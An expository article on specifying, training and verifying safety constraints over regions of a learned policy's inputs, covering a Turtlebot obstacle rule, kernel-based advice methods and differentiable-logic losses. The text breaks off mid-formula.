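# Safety constraints on regions of input space for learned policies

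## What is a safety constraint on a region of a policy's inputs?

A safety constraint on a region of a learned policy's inputs requires the output to meet a given condition whenever the input is in that region. A learned policy is a function, fitted to data or shaped by trial and error, that takes an input and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The input may be a row of sensor readings, a camera image or a prompt to a language model. Engineers want such constraints because good behaviour on average is little evidence of how a policy will handle the rare inputs where a mistake does harm. They often know in advance what the policy must not do on those inputs, even if they could never write down the rest of its behaviour.

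A region is a set of inputs. Somebody has to settle which inputs belong to it, and can do so with inequalities, with a classifier that sorts inputs into members and non-members, or with a description in words. A rule pairs a region with a condition that the output must meet at every input in that region. With f for the policy, X for the region and Y for the set of acceptable outputs, the rule reads:

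for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses this implication as the general form of a property that a network can have. Other authors call X the precondition and Y the postcondition. Whether a policy satisfies the constraint doesn't depend on how often it receives inputs from X or how well it performs on other inputs, so even a policy that never receives an input from X in practice either satisfies the constraint or violates it.

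### A robot with seven sensors

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) provides a concrete example, using a small wheeled robot called the Turtlebot 3. The robot has seven laser distance sensors, spaced 30° apart across the half-circle in front of it, each with a range of one metre. Its policy is a small neural network with nine inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the seven sensor readings, the direction of a target and the distance to it. The network outputs three scores: y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Forward moves it 5 cm, and left and right turn it 30° on the spot.

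The robot must not choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead and it has room to turn. "Directly ahead" now has to become numbers. If x₀ to x₆ are the sensors from left to right, so that x₃ faces the front, the region is:

- 0.135 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.185 (something is close in front)
- 0.2 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for the other six sensors (the other directions are clear)
- 0 ≤ x₇ ≤ 1 (the target may lie in any direction)
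- 0.2 ≤ x₈ ≤ 1 (the robot has not yet arrived)

The numbers come from the robot's hardware. Its sensor unit sits in the middle, so the robot's body keeps every reading above 0.135. Amir and colleagues found that the robot needs a front distance of at least 0.185 to step forward without a collision, and they treated 0.2 as enough clearance for any of the three actions.

The region is a nine-dimensional box. A box is a simple kind of polytope, a region bounded by flat faces and defined as the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This box needs eighteen inequalities, two per input, and fills about one per cent of the cube of all scaled inputs (0.05 × 0.8⁷).

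The condition on the output is a ranking of the scores:

max(y₁, y₂) > y₀.

At least one of the turns must score higher than forward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the same condition for the same kind of robot. However, technical papers may specify the unsafe outputs instead of the safe ones. Amir and colleagues write the forbidden outcome (y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂), and in the general definitions of Marzari and colleagues, Y stands for the unsafe outputs. This convention suits a program that looks for violations, since it can search the forbidden set directly.

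The ranking is enough only because the robot always takes the top-scoring action. If the policy instead chose actions at random, with probabilities set by the scores, it could still occasionally choose forward even when forward ranked last. The rule would then have to cap the probability of forward.

### Regions and neighbourhoods

Much of the work on checking neural networks concerns a narrower sort of rule. Take one example x₀, say a photograph of a car, and require the same label for every input within a small distance ε of it:

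X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}.

This property is called local robustness, and it is one choice of X and Y in the notation of Liu and colleagues. It has been a natural choice for images. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines the classification of an image as safe if the label stays the same throughout a small region around that image.

For the robot, one could take a single reading with 0.16 in front and let every input shift by up to 0.02. This is a fair model of sensor noise but a poor model of "an obstacle is ahead", because it covers only one arrangement of the room and others nearly identical to it. Covering the whole region would take about 64 billion such neighbourhoods, each 0.04 wide in every input.

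Robustness and safety also differ in content. A policy that picks forward at x₀ and at every neighbour of x₀ is perfectly robust there, but it drives into the wall. A policy may also switch from left to right within the region without breaking the obstacle rule, even though it fails a robustness test at the switch. Marzari and colleagues observe that robustness and safety can coincide for single decisions. They do when X is a neighbourhood of an obstacle reading and the condition rules out the unsafe action, but the safety then comes from the condition, and somebody had to know which action was unsafe in order to write it.

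### Sampled points and all points

Suppose an engineer feeds the policy a million random inputs from the region and it never chooses forward. She has learned that violations are rare under her way of sampling. But suppose the violating set, the inputs in the region at which the policy breaks the rule, is a box one tenth as wide as the region in each of the nine dimensions, so that it occupies a billionth of the volume. A million uniform samples miss it with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and a billion samples still miss it more than a third of the time. The inputs the policy receives in use may not be uniformly distributed either. A robot parked in one corner can produce the same violating reading for hours.

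Testing can reveal bugs in software but can never show that there are none, as Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 (quoted in University of Washington, 2014). The problem is worse for neural networks than for many programs because their input space is effectively infinite, as Liu and colleagues put it. If the policy breaks the rule at any input in the region, that input is a counterexample and disproves the rule. Proving the rule requires an argument that covers the whole region at once, however many tests the policy has passed. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove the rule or to find a counterexample.

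A proof covers only the X that the engineer specified. If the engineer enters the robot's width as 0.165 when it is 0.185, the proof remains valid, but the robot can still hit a wall.

### Soft and hard constraints

The formula does not specify what should happen when the rule conflicts with something else that training rewards. Amir and colleagues' Turtlebot policy earned reward for progress towards the target, lost a small amount at every step, gained a point for arriving and lost a point for hitting an obstacle. Training therefore discouraged collisions but did not rule them out, because the collision penalty was only one term in a sum that also favoured short paths.

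A hard constraint is a rule that the policy may never violate inside its region. A soft constraint is a rule whose violation costs something in training but remains possible. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put the two in a common notation. Let c measure by how much the output misses the condition. For the robot one can take c(x) = y₀ − max(y₁, y₂), which is positive when forward wins. The hard version (leaving ties aside) is

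c(x) ≤ 0.

The soft version is

c(x) ≤ ε, with ε ≥ 0,

together with a penalty in the training objective that vanishes only when ε is zero. The variable ε is the slack. (It has nothing to do with the ε that measured the size of a neighbourhood.) In effect the learner can buy a violation, and the penalty sets the price. Brunke and colleagues place a probabilistic version in between, in which c ≤ 0 has to hold with at least some probability p. At p = 1 it becomes the hard constraint again.

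Whether a constraint should be hard or soft depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a car crash, but warns that they require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It finds soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, for preferences rather than physical limits, and for violations the system can recover from. By that standard, the obstacle rule would be hard for a forklift and could well be soft for a toy. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safety in reinforcement learning (training by reward) uses soft constraints, mainly because the learner then needs no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings.

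The words "soft" and "hard" also have a second use. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a soft constraint as a limit on the number of crashes per trajectory and a hard one as never crashing into a pedestrian. Brunke and colleagues likewise class a limit on the expected total cost of a run as a soft constraint. Such a limit differs from a region rule with slack because it applies to cost summed over time and averaged over runs. A policy can therefore stay within the limit and still drive at the same obstacle every time it receives a particular sensor reading.

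Whoever checks the finished policy faces the same question in either case: does f(x) lie in Y for every x in X?

### One decision and a whole trajectory

The obstacle rule concerns a single decision and depends only on the policy. A trajectory rule covers the entire run. For the navigating robot, Marzari and colleagues require that for every starting state s₀ in a set X₀ and every time t ≥ 0, the state sₜ is not a collision. Because sₜ depends on how the world responds to each action, a trajectory rule is a claim about both the policy and its surroundings.

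Suppose now that somebody has proved the obstacle rule at every point of its region. The robot can still crash. Put it in a passage that narrows to a dead end:

| Moment | Front reading | Nearest side reading | Is the input in the region? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | No, the front is clear | Forward |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | No, the front is clear | Forward |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | No, a side is too close | Forward, and it hits the wall |

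At the third moment an obstacle is ahead, but the region includes only inputs with at least 0.2 in every other direction. This input lies outside the region, so the rule does not apply, and the policy has obeyed it at every step.

Widening the region to include cramped corners would not help much, because with less than 0.2 of clearance the robot may not have room to turn either. The mistake came earlier, at inputs where the way ahead was open and going forward looked harmless. A one-step rule could forbid going forward at those inputs too, but someone would first have to work out where the steps lead to know to write it.

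The front beam can miss an obstacle slightly to one side that the robot's body will still hit, which is why Amir and colleagues wrote separate rules for obstacles to the front-left and front-right. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that the robot and its environment keep changing while it senses and computes, so a front reading of 0.3 may come from a person who has since stepped closer. Besides avoiding collisions, the policy must reach its target. A policy that alternates forever between turning right and turning left breaks no collision rule but never gets there, and describing this failure requires referring to at least two consecutive decisions.

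*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a trajectory rule under which the state must remain in a safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. This is much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step, because the risk compounds over a run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 500 steps stays safe throughout with a probability of only about 0.61.

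*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that absolute safety is unattainable for a navigation robot much like this one, and uses a list of one-step rules instead. The list separately covers obstacles in front, to the left, slightly to the left, and so on. Such rules need no map of the room, and a violation is a definite fault that somebody can reproduce and repair. But obeying a one-step rule is best taken to mean only that the policy avoids one particular mistake.

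### Three problems

A rule affects a policy only if it is enforced, either during training or by a mechanism wrapped around the trained policy. Enforcement may require overriding behavior that the data would otherwise produce. The designer must also decide how strictly the rule binds. A soft constraint lets the learner violate the rule but adds a penalty for the amount of violation, called slack, while a hard constraint allows no violation.

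Learned policies often follow a rule almost everywhere, so somebody has to judge whether approximate compliance is enough. If the robot's policy breaks the obstacle rule on a billionth of the region, it violates the rule, strictly speaking. Whether the policy is unsafe depends on where that billionth lies, whether the robot ever goes there and what happens when it does. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, object that a verdict of only safe or unsafe treats marginal faults the same as severe ones. Their objection is reasonable, but a graded verdict requires somebody to decide which faults are tolerable, and they accept that this depends on the analyst's judgement.

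The remaining problem is to specify and check regions in very large input spaces. The robot was an easy case because each of its nine inputs has a physical meaning, and eighteen inequalities were enough to express "obstacle ahead, room to turn". *Let's Keep It Safe* (2019) describes writing such constraints by hand as slow and error-prone, even for experts, once the space of states and actions is large. If a colour camera of 640 by 480 pixels replaced the seven distance sensors, the policy would have more than 900,000 inputs, none of them meaningful alone, and nobody knows how to write the inequalities that pick out the images with an obstacle in them. Huang and colleagues saw this as the main difficulty with image classifiers, which have no formal specification in the usual sense because the standard they should meet is human perception. For prompts to a language model, even the idea of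 a small neighbourhood is doubtful, since adding one "not" can reverse a request.

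## How does a written rule become advice that a learner can partly follow?

Advice is a rule that a learner may depart from where the data contradict it. Researchers first gave advice to reinforcement learners to shorten training rather than to make them safe. A soccer program that starts with random moves may need thousands of games to learn to shoot when it is close to an open goal, a rule that a person could have given it before training.

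In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik had a person watch the learner and occasionally write a suggestion in a simple programming language. Their method used neural-network techniques to insert these programs into the agent's utility function, and further training refined them. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), they found that advice given at any stage of training raised the expected reward. Once training resumed, however, it could change the inserted rule's weights like any others, and nobody could easily tell how much of the rule was left.

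*Knowledge-Based Kernel Approximation* (Mangasarian, Shavlik and Wild, 2004) introduces knowledge-based kernel regression, which keeps the rule outside the model and adds it to the training problem as a constraint alongside the data. Any departure from the rule is measured as a number. The method fits a real-valued function f to examples. In reinforcement learning, f is usually a Q value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The learner fits one such function per action and normally takes the action with the highest value, just as the Turtlebot took the action with the highest score.

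### From a region to a few linear conditions

The rule has the form

Bx ≤ d implies f(x) ≥ h'x + β.

Each row of the matrix B, with the matching entry of d, gives one linear inequality on the input x, so the region is a polytope. The expression h'x + β is a lower bound on the output in that region. The prime turns the column of numbers h into a row, so h'x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Often h is zero and the bound is the constant β, as in "within 15 metres of the goal, shooting is worth at least 1".

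Take a linear f first, f(x) = w'x + b. Training has to choose w and b so that

(w − h)'x + b − β ≥ 0

at every x in the region. That is an infinite number of constraints. Mangasarian and colleagues prove that, if the region contains at least one point, all of them hold exactly when there is a list of numbers u ≥ 0, one for each inequality that defines the region, with

B'u + w − h = 0 and −d'u + b − β ≥ 0.

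Half of the proof takes one line. For any x in the region Bx ≤ d, and since u is non-negative, u'Bx ≤ d'u. The equation allows −B'u to stand in for w − h, so

(w − h)'x + b − β = −u'Bx + b − β ≥ −d'u + b − β ≥ 0.

So u is a recipe for adding up the region's own inequalities in such a way that the rule comes out as the sum.

For the converse, suppose the rule holds. Then (w − h)'x is at least β − b everywhere in the region. Finding its lowest value there is a linear program, and a linear program with a finite optimum has a dual with the same optimum. Here the dual is to maximise −d'u over all u ≥ 0 with B'u = −(w − h). Its solution satisfies the equation, and it also satisfies the inequality because −d'u equals the lowest value of (w − h)'x, which is at least β − b.

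Mangasarian and colleagues reach the same result through Motzkin's theorem of the alternative, which guarantees that exactly one of two paired systems of linear inequalities has a solution. Here, a solution to one system is a counterexample to the rule, and a solution to the other is a suitable u. The region must be non-empty because every rule holds on an empty region, even if no suitable u exists.

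For a rule over the robot's nine-dimensional box, the infinite list of constraints reduces to nine equations and one inequality in eighteen non-negative unknowns. B, d, h and β are fixed, so the unknowns w, b and u never multiply one another, and an ordinary linear-program solver can find them while fitting the data.

If the rule doesn't mention an input, that input's column in B is all zeros, so the equation forces its weight in w to equal its weight in h. If h is zero, the model has to give that input zero weight, both inside and outside the region. This is because the region has no limits in that direction, so any non-zero weight would break the rule at some value of the input. Including the lowest and highest possible values of every input in the definition of the region fixes this problem. The robot's box already includes them.

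### What the slack permits

Mangasarian and colleagues were not certain that a given rule could be satisfied at all, and they wanted to balance it against the data. They therefore loosened both conditions with slack variables. For a linear f the loosened conditions are

−z ≤ B'u + w − h ≤ z and −d'u + b − β + ζ ≥ 0.

Here z ≥ 0 has one entry per input and ζ ≥ 0 is a single number. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, train linear models of this kind by minimising

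‖w‖₁ + ν|b| + C‖s‖₁ + μ₁‖z‖₁ + μ₂ζ,

where s holds the errors on the training examples and the double bars stand for a sum of absolute values. The terms in w and b favour simple models. C is the price of missing the data, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the prices of missing the rule.

The same algebra as before tells how far f can fall below its floor. Write r for B'u + w − h, so that no entry of r exceeds the matching entry of z in size. For any x in the region,

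f(x) − h'x − β = r'x − u'Bx + b − β ≥ −z'|x| − d'u + b − β ≥ −(ζ + z'|x|).

The shortfall is therefore at most ζ + z'|x|, where |x| contains the absolute values of the inputs. The ζ term is the same everywhere, but z'|x| grows with the magnitude of the inputs and may grow without limit in an unbounded region.

Now some numbers. Let x be the distance to the goal in metres and f(x) the value of shooting. The rule is that f(x) ≥ 1 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 15, and the data favour

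f(x) = −0.1x + 2.2.

This line falls with distance, so the worst point is x = 15, where f = 0.7. The region has two inequalities, x ≤ 15 and −x ≤ 0, and the exact conditions become

u₁ − u₂ = 0.1 and 15u₁ ≤ 1.2.

The equation requires u₁ to be at least 0.1 and the inequality requires it to be at most 0.08, so no u satisfies both. With u₁ = 0.1 and u₂ = 0, the inequality fails by 0.3, so it needs slack ζ = 0.3, which is exactly how far f(x) falls below 1 at x = 15. If b were 2.5 instead of 2.2, u₁ = 0.1 would work without slack. Multiplying x ≤ 15 by 0.1 and subtracting the result from 2.5 gives f(x) ≥ 1, with equality at x = 15. With b = 2.2, the line breaks the rule everywhere beyond 12 metres, which is a fifth of the region. How much weight to give a violating set of that size is a separate question.

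The solver can also allow the same line by setting u₁ = 0.08, z = 0.02 and ζ = 0. The bound at x = 15 is then 0.02 × 15, which is again 0.3. But with Maclin and colleagues' starting values, μ₁ = 10 and μ₂ = 100, the slack in z adds a penalty of 0.2, while the slack in ζ would add 30.

Suppose the training examples lie exactly on the original line, spread evenly between 0 and 15 metres. Tilting the line to −0.08x + 2.2 satisfies the rule but adds an average error of 0.15. Maclin and colleagues put a weight of 100 on the average error, so tilting adds 15 to the objective that the solver minimises. Keeping the original line violates the rule but adds a penalty of only 0.2, so the solver keeps it. If ζ were the only slack available, the violation would add 30, and the solver would tilt the line to satisfy the rule. Measuring the distance in centimetres would divide z by a hundred and reduce the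 penalty for the violation from 0.2 to 0.002.

So the penalty is a poor measure of how badly a policy breaks a rule. For a linear f, a better measure is the smallest ζ that satisfies the conditions after training, with w and b held fixed and z set to zero. By duality, this equals the worst shortfall over the whole region, or zero if the rule holds. A high enough penalty weight also drives the slack to zero, and in a linear program a finite weight is enough as long as some model meets the rule. But the weight needed depends on the data, and a reinforcement learner keeps collecting new data.

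### Curved functions and false rules

To fit curves, Mangasarian and colleagues replace w'x with a weighted sum of kernels, which measure how similar x is to each training point. They use the Gaussian kernel, whose value decreases with distance. Their derivation carries over only if they also apply the kernel to the region, which turns Bx ≤ d into an inequality among similarities. Mangasarian and Wild (2006) later acknowledged in *Nonlinear Knowledge in Kernel Approximation* that this inequality is hard to relate to the original one. The resulting bound is valid, but it applies to the transformed region rather than the one the engineer wrote down.

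The rules still helped a good deal in the 2004 experiments. One task was to recover sin(πx)/(πx), which peaks at 1 when x = 0, from 52 noisy points away from the peak and three points at x = 0 with values 1, 0 and −1. The last two were included to mislead the learner. The average error was 0.31 without a rule and 0.09 with the rule that f is at least about 0.9 for x between −¼ and ¼.

A stranger result came from the surface f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, for which the learner had eleven exact values along one diagonal. Mangasarian and colleagues added two rules about narrow wedges where the surface is negative. One of them required f ≤ 10x₁. At the point (−4, 2), which lies in its wedge, the true value is −8, but the rule requires −40 or less. The rule holds only where x₂ is at least 10, and the test square ended at 5. Both rules were false at every test point they covered except the origin, yet adding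 them cut the average error from 4.84 to 0.20. They were excellent as advice because they indicated roughly which way the surface bends, but they were unusable as specifications, and the fitted surface must have violated them by a wide margin.

The one test on real data used records of 194 patients to predict how many lymph nodes a breast cancer had reached. The rule was that at least one node is affected when tumour size and three measurements of the cells are all high. Adding this rule modestly cut the average error, from 3.75 nodes to 3.35, but the average patient had 3.30 affected nodes, and Mangasarian and colleagues say that neither model is accurate.

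### Values and preferences

The first trial of the method on reinforcement learning was a game of simulated soccer called KeepAway, in which three keepers try to hold the ball against two takers for as long as they can. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes. Two rules went in at the start:

- If the nearest taker is at least 8 metres away, holding is worth the average value of holding plus one second of possession for every metre beyond 8.
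- If a taker is closing in, a teammate stands further away than the takers and the passing lane is at least 45° wide, passing to that teammate is worth more than average, by an amount that grows with the width of the lane.

After 2,500 games, keepers given advice held the ball significantly longer than keepers trained with the same data-fitting method but no advice (ten runs each, p < 0.01). The rules used "average" as a stopgap because nobody knew beforehand which number would count as a high value. The program computed the average from the training data.

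Maclin and colleagues saw this as the main drawback of value advice. One of their rules for BreakAway, another soccer game, gives shooting a value of at least 1 when the player is within 15 metres of the goal's centre and the angle between the centre and the goalie is at least 25°. A goal in that game earns 2 points and a missed shot earns 0, so the rule implies that at least half of such shots go in. In the group's experiments the following year, a goal earned 1 point, so the same rule would have implied that every such shot goes in. A coach can tell that shooting is better than passing from there without knowing how many points a goal earns or how often shots go in.

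Preference advice lets the coach say just that:

Bx ≤ d implies Qₚ(x) − Qₙ(x) ≥ β,

where p is the preferred action, n the other one and β a margin. For linear models the difference between two Q values is itself linear, with weights wₚ − wₙ and offset bₚ − bₙ, so the earlier derivation applies with h = 0. The only change is that the solver has to fit the models of all the actions together, since a rule now ties them to each other. Torrey, Walker and colleagues, in *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task*, point out a further benefit: a preference can survive a change of the reward scheme that would make the old values meaningless.

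A preference is also much closer to a safety rule, because it concerns what the policy does. As long as the slack bound ζ + z'|x| stays below β throughout the region, the preferred action still ranks above the other one at every point, even though the learner has not fully met the rule. The Turtlebot's obstacle rule doesn't quite fit this form, because it requires that left or right outrank forward, and a single preference can't express the "or". An engineer could split the region by the direction of the target and prefer left in one part and right in the other, but these preferences would be stricter than safety requires.

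### The BreakAway experiment

In the version of BreakAway that Maclin and colleagues tested, two attackers try to score against a goalie within ten seconds. Thirteen features describe the field to the attacker with the ball: seven distances, five angles and the time left. That attacker can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. The reward is 2 for a goal, 0 for a missed shot, and -1 for losing the ball or running out of time. The simulator adds noise to what the players sense and do. Attackers who act at random score in fewer than 3 per cent of games, so a learner without advice rarely sees a goal early on.

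The experiment compared three learners. The first had no advice. The second had value advice, with one rule for each of the six actions. These included the shooting rule above, a rule to pass from more than 15 metres out to a teammate who is nearer the goal and at least 3 metres from the goalie, and a rule against moving away from the goal when far from it. A rule against an action stated that the action's value was below the average in the training data. The third learner had preference advice, which was to prefer shooting to all five other actions when the shooting rule applied, and passing to all five others when the passing rule applied.

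Each learner played ten runs of 25,000 games, refitting its models every 100 games on at most 2,000 examples per action. The models were linear and used tile coding rather than the raw features alone. Tile coding divides each feature's range into overlapping intervals and gives the model a yes-or-no input for each interval. At the end, the preference learner earned significantly more reward per game than either of the other learners (p < 0.001 in both comparisons).

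It is harder to say why, because the two advised learners received different rules as well as different kinds of rule, with ten pairwise preferences for one and six statements about values for the other. Maclin and colleagues tuned the weight on the data for the learner without advice and chose μ₁ and μ₂ without tuning them. Their result is good evidence that two sensible preferences help in this game, but weaker evidence that preferences beat values in general. The case for that rests more on how hard it is to name a value.

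The penalties were also close to zero by the time of the comparison, because Maclin and colleagues multiplied them by e^(−games/2500), which is about 1/22,000 at 25,000 games. Pressure to obey the rules therefore probably explains little of the advised learner's lead at that point. More likely, the advice had steered early play towards situations in which the attackers scored, and they had learned from those.

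### Constraining points instead of regions

By 2006 the group was dissatisfied with the slack variables z and ζ. In *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods*, Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues describe z as measuring how far the solver has to rotate a rule's conditions to make them consistent with the model, and ζ as measuring how far it has to shift them. Someone correcting a bad rule would often prefer to change it in another way, such as by shrinking the region it covers. The auxiliary variables u also made the optimization programs large.

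Their replacement drops the region from the training problem. It looks up which data points satisfy the rule's conditions and requires

f(xᵢ) + mᵢ ≥ β

at each of them, where mᵢ ≥ 0 is that point's own slack and the penalty is proportional to the average of the mᵢ. If too few points match, the program invents some inside the region, which it can do because the constraint needs no label. Any rule will serve as long as a program can test whether a point matches it.

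Maclin and colleagues ran a new round of BreakAway, with 5,000 games and ten trials, in which they gave three preferences and limited each to between 10 and 100 points. The point-wise learner scored significantly more often than a learner without advice at all five checkpoints, which were 1,000 games apart. The older method, which constrains the whole region, scored significantly more often at the first three. The point-wise method took about half as much computing time as the older one. Maclin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two perform about equally well.

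They perform equally well at scoring goals, but the penalty does not guarantee compliance. If the matching data points for the earlier line −0.1x + 2.2 lie at 2, 5 and 11 metres, its values there are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.1. These are all above 1, so every mᵢ is zero and so is the penalty. The policy still breaks the rule everywhere beyond 12 metres, and nothing in the training problem shows it.

Points do make it possible to use regions with curved boundaries. Mangasarian and Wild write the rule as

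g(x) ≤ 0 implies f(x) ≥ h(x),

where g and h may be any functions at all. They look for a v ≥ 0 such that f(x) − h(x) + v'g(x) ≥ 0 at every x in the domain. If such a v exists, the rule follows at once: wherever g(x) ≤ 0, the term v'g(x) can't be positive, so f(x) − h(x) can't be negative. This needs no assumption about g, h or f. The converse, that a true rule always has such a v, needs convexity and a few other conditions.

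This form let them replace the two false rules for the surface x₁x₂ with a true one (where x₁x₂ ≤ 1, f ≤ x₁x₂). They also returned to the lymph node example, this time using only tumour size, and applied a rule to the sizes that were common enough among earlier patients, according to a fitted density. The rule cut the root-mean-square error from 5.92 to 5.04. The condition on v must again hold at infinitely many x, but this time no finite set of linear conditions can replace it. Mangasarian and Wild instead impose it on a mesh of points (400 tumour sizes in the medical example), each with its own slack, and prove nothing about the points in between.

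Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, observe that soft constraints and constraints at finitely many points share this lack of any guarantee elsewhere, and they show how to get one for kernel models. Cover the region with small balls centred on mesh points x₁ to x_M. For the simple rule f(x) + b ≥ 0, require at each centre

f(xₘ) + b ≥ η‖f‖,

where ‖f‖ measures how strongly the function can vary and η is a number computed from the kernel and the radius of the balls. Within a ball f can't differ from its value at the centre by more than η‖f‖, so f(x) + b ≥ 0 holds at every point of the region. The buffer makes the rule stricter than it had to be, and the fit to the data suffers accordingly, by an amount that Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó can bound. The region must be bounded and the mesh must cover it. That is easy in one or two dimensions. Over the robot's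 box, where neighbourhoods 0.04 wide numbered about 64 billion, it is out of the question at that spacing.

### Wrong advice and safety rules

Slack is very useful when advice may be wrong. Torrey and colleagues relied on it when they had a program write the advice. They took a model trained on KeepAway, used a hand-made table to translate its features and actions into those of BreakAway, and extracted five preferences. One was roughly to move ahead if holding the ball would be safer than passing it towards a teammate or the goal. Some of this advice was bound to be wrong. They argued that it should do no harm in the long run because experience could refine or override it, and their learner did better with the transferred advice than without it.

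A learner can correct wrong advice only where it has experience. In a synthetic test, Maclin and colleagues gave a rule that one function was at least 5 throughout a region, although its true value at one corner was 3. The learner that constrained whole regions did poorly with very few training examples, which they attributed to the advice being useful but imperfect. Later examples made up for this, but the error could have remained if none had come from that corner.

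The same fact partly helps safety rules. They often concern situations that the learner has rarely or never met, and a region constraint can shape the model there without any examples. Once the policy enters those situations, the data start to count against the rule, even if they are accurate. Suppose a robot can save time by driving close to obstacles and does so without an accident in 99 runs out of 100. Its estimates of reward will favour driving close. The solver then handles a rule against driving close just as it handles the false rules about the surface x₁x₂. Both disagree with the data, and slack lets the solver break either for a penalty, whether the rule is mistaken or only inconvenient.

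Fading the penalties, as the soccer experiments did, weakens a safety rule further and would leave it weakest after deployment. Fading suits a coach's tips because experience gradually replaces them. Exploration can also break the rule, since the BreakAway attackers chose at random in 2.5 per cent of their decisions, whatever the Q values.

Later work on advice has mostly given the learner more freedom to overrule it. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) has advisers state how sure they are of each opinion. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, a method under which the agent reaches an optimal policy even when the advice misleads it. This guarantee is ideal for tips but wrong for a safety rule, because the rule then has no influence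 on which policies count as optimal. If the reward favours driving close to obstacles, the final policy will do so despite the rule.

Soft advice can also do more harm than the adviser expects. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) advised an agent learning the Atari game Kangaroo to go up whenever it was on a ladder. Their method followed advice only with a certain probability, but it also raised the advised action's value slightly above that of every other action. The agent got stuck in a loop of climbing down the ladder so that it could climb up again, and each step up obeyed the advice. Results were better when the agent asked for advice in the states where it was least certain and the adviser also named the condition that mattered, such as "oxygen is low" in the diving game Seaquest. Naming the condition amounts to specifying a region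 of input space. The policy then met 75 per cent of a set of reference rules written by GPT-5, compared with 44 per cent when the adviser named only the preferred action and 21 per cent without advice.

With linear models, an engineer who wants to use advice for safety can compute the worst shortfall over the region after every refit and reject any model in which it reaches the margin β. This requires solving one small linear program per rule. A neural network trained with penalties also trades off following the rule against fitting the data, but finding its lowest value over a polytope is no longer a linear program.

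## How are rules over regions trained into neural networks?

The exact method for linear models fails for neural networks because their neurons switch on and off. In the most common design, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. This step is the ReLU, relu(v) = max(0, v). A network with one input and three such neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

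f(x) = 1 − 4 relu(x − 2) + 8 relu(x − 2.5) − 4 relu(x − 3).

Let x be a single sensor reading, scaled to run from 0 to 4, and let f(x) be the better turn's score minus forward's score. The rule is f(x) ≥ 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 4. The value of f(x) is 1 up to x = 2, falls to −1 at x = 2.5, returns to 1 by x = 3 and stays there. The network therefore breaks the rule between x = 2.25 and x = 2.75, an eighth of the region.

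As long as no neuron switches, f is linear, so one could cut the region at 2, 2.5 and 3 and look for a separate list u on each piece. That works for a finished network of three neurons, but N neurons have 2ᴺ on-off patterns, and the number that occur inside a region can be enormous. During training, the cuts also depend on weights that are still unknown. The matrix B, which was fixed for a linear model, therefore contains unknowns that multiply the unknowns in u, and the training problem is no longer a linear program. Even for a finished network, Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, need a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every neuron. Such programs are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

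Researchers have penalised violations at sampled points, limited the average amount of violation per run, or trained on a bound that covers the whole region.

### Translating a rule into a loss

In 2019 Fischer and colleagues published DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which turns a logical formula into a number that training can reduce. The number is zero exactly when the formula is true. The translation needs only three steps:

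- t ≤ t' becomes max(0, t − t').
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their losses, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes the product of their losses, which is zero if either is zero.

Leaving ties aside, the Turtlebot's obstacle rule is "y₀ ≤ y₁ or y₀ ≤ y₂", so the loss is

max(0, y₀ − y₁) × max(0, y₀ − y₂).

If forward scores 2, left 1.5 and right 0, the loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Raising left's score by a small amount cuts the loss by twice that amount, while raising right's score cuts it by half that amount. Training therefore mostly raises left, which already scores higher than right. Once left passes 2, the loss is zero, whatever right's score is. The loss can therefore express the rule that left or right should be preferred to forward, which a single preference between two actions could not.

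The region enters through a search. As *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes it, the optimiser looks inside the region for an input with the highest loss and then changes the weights to reduce the loss there. With θ for the weights, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write the objective as the average over the training data of

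λ × (error on the data) + (1 − λ) × max over x in X of (rule loss of f_θ at x).

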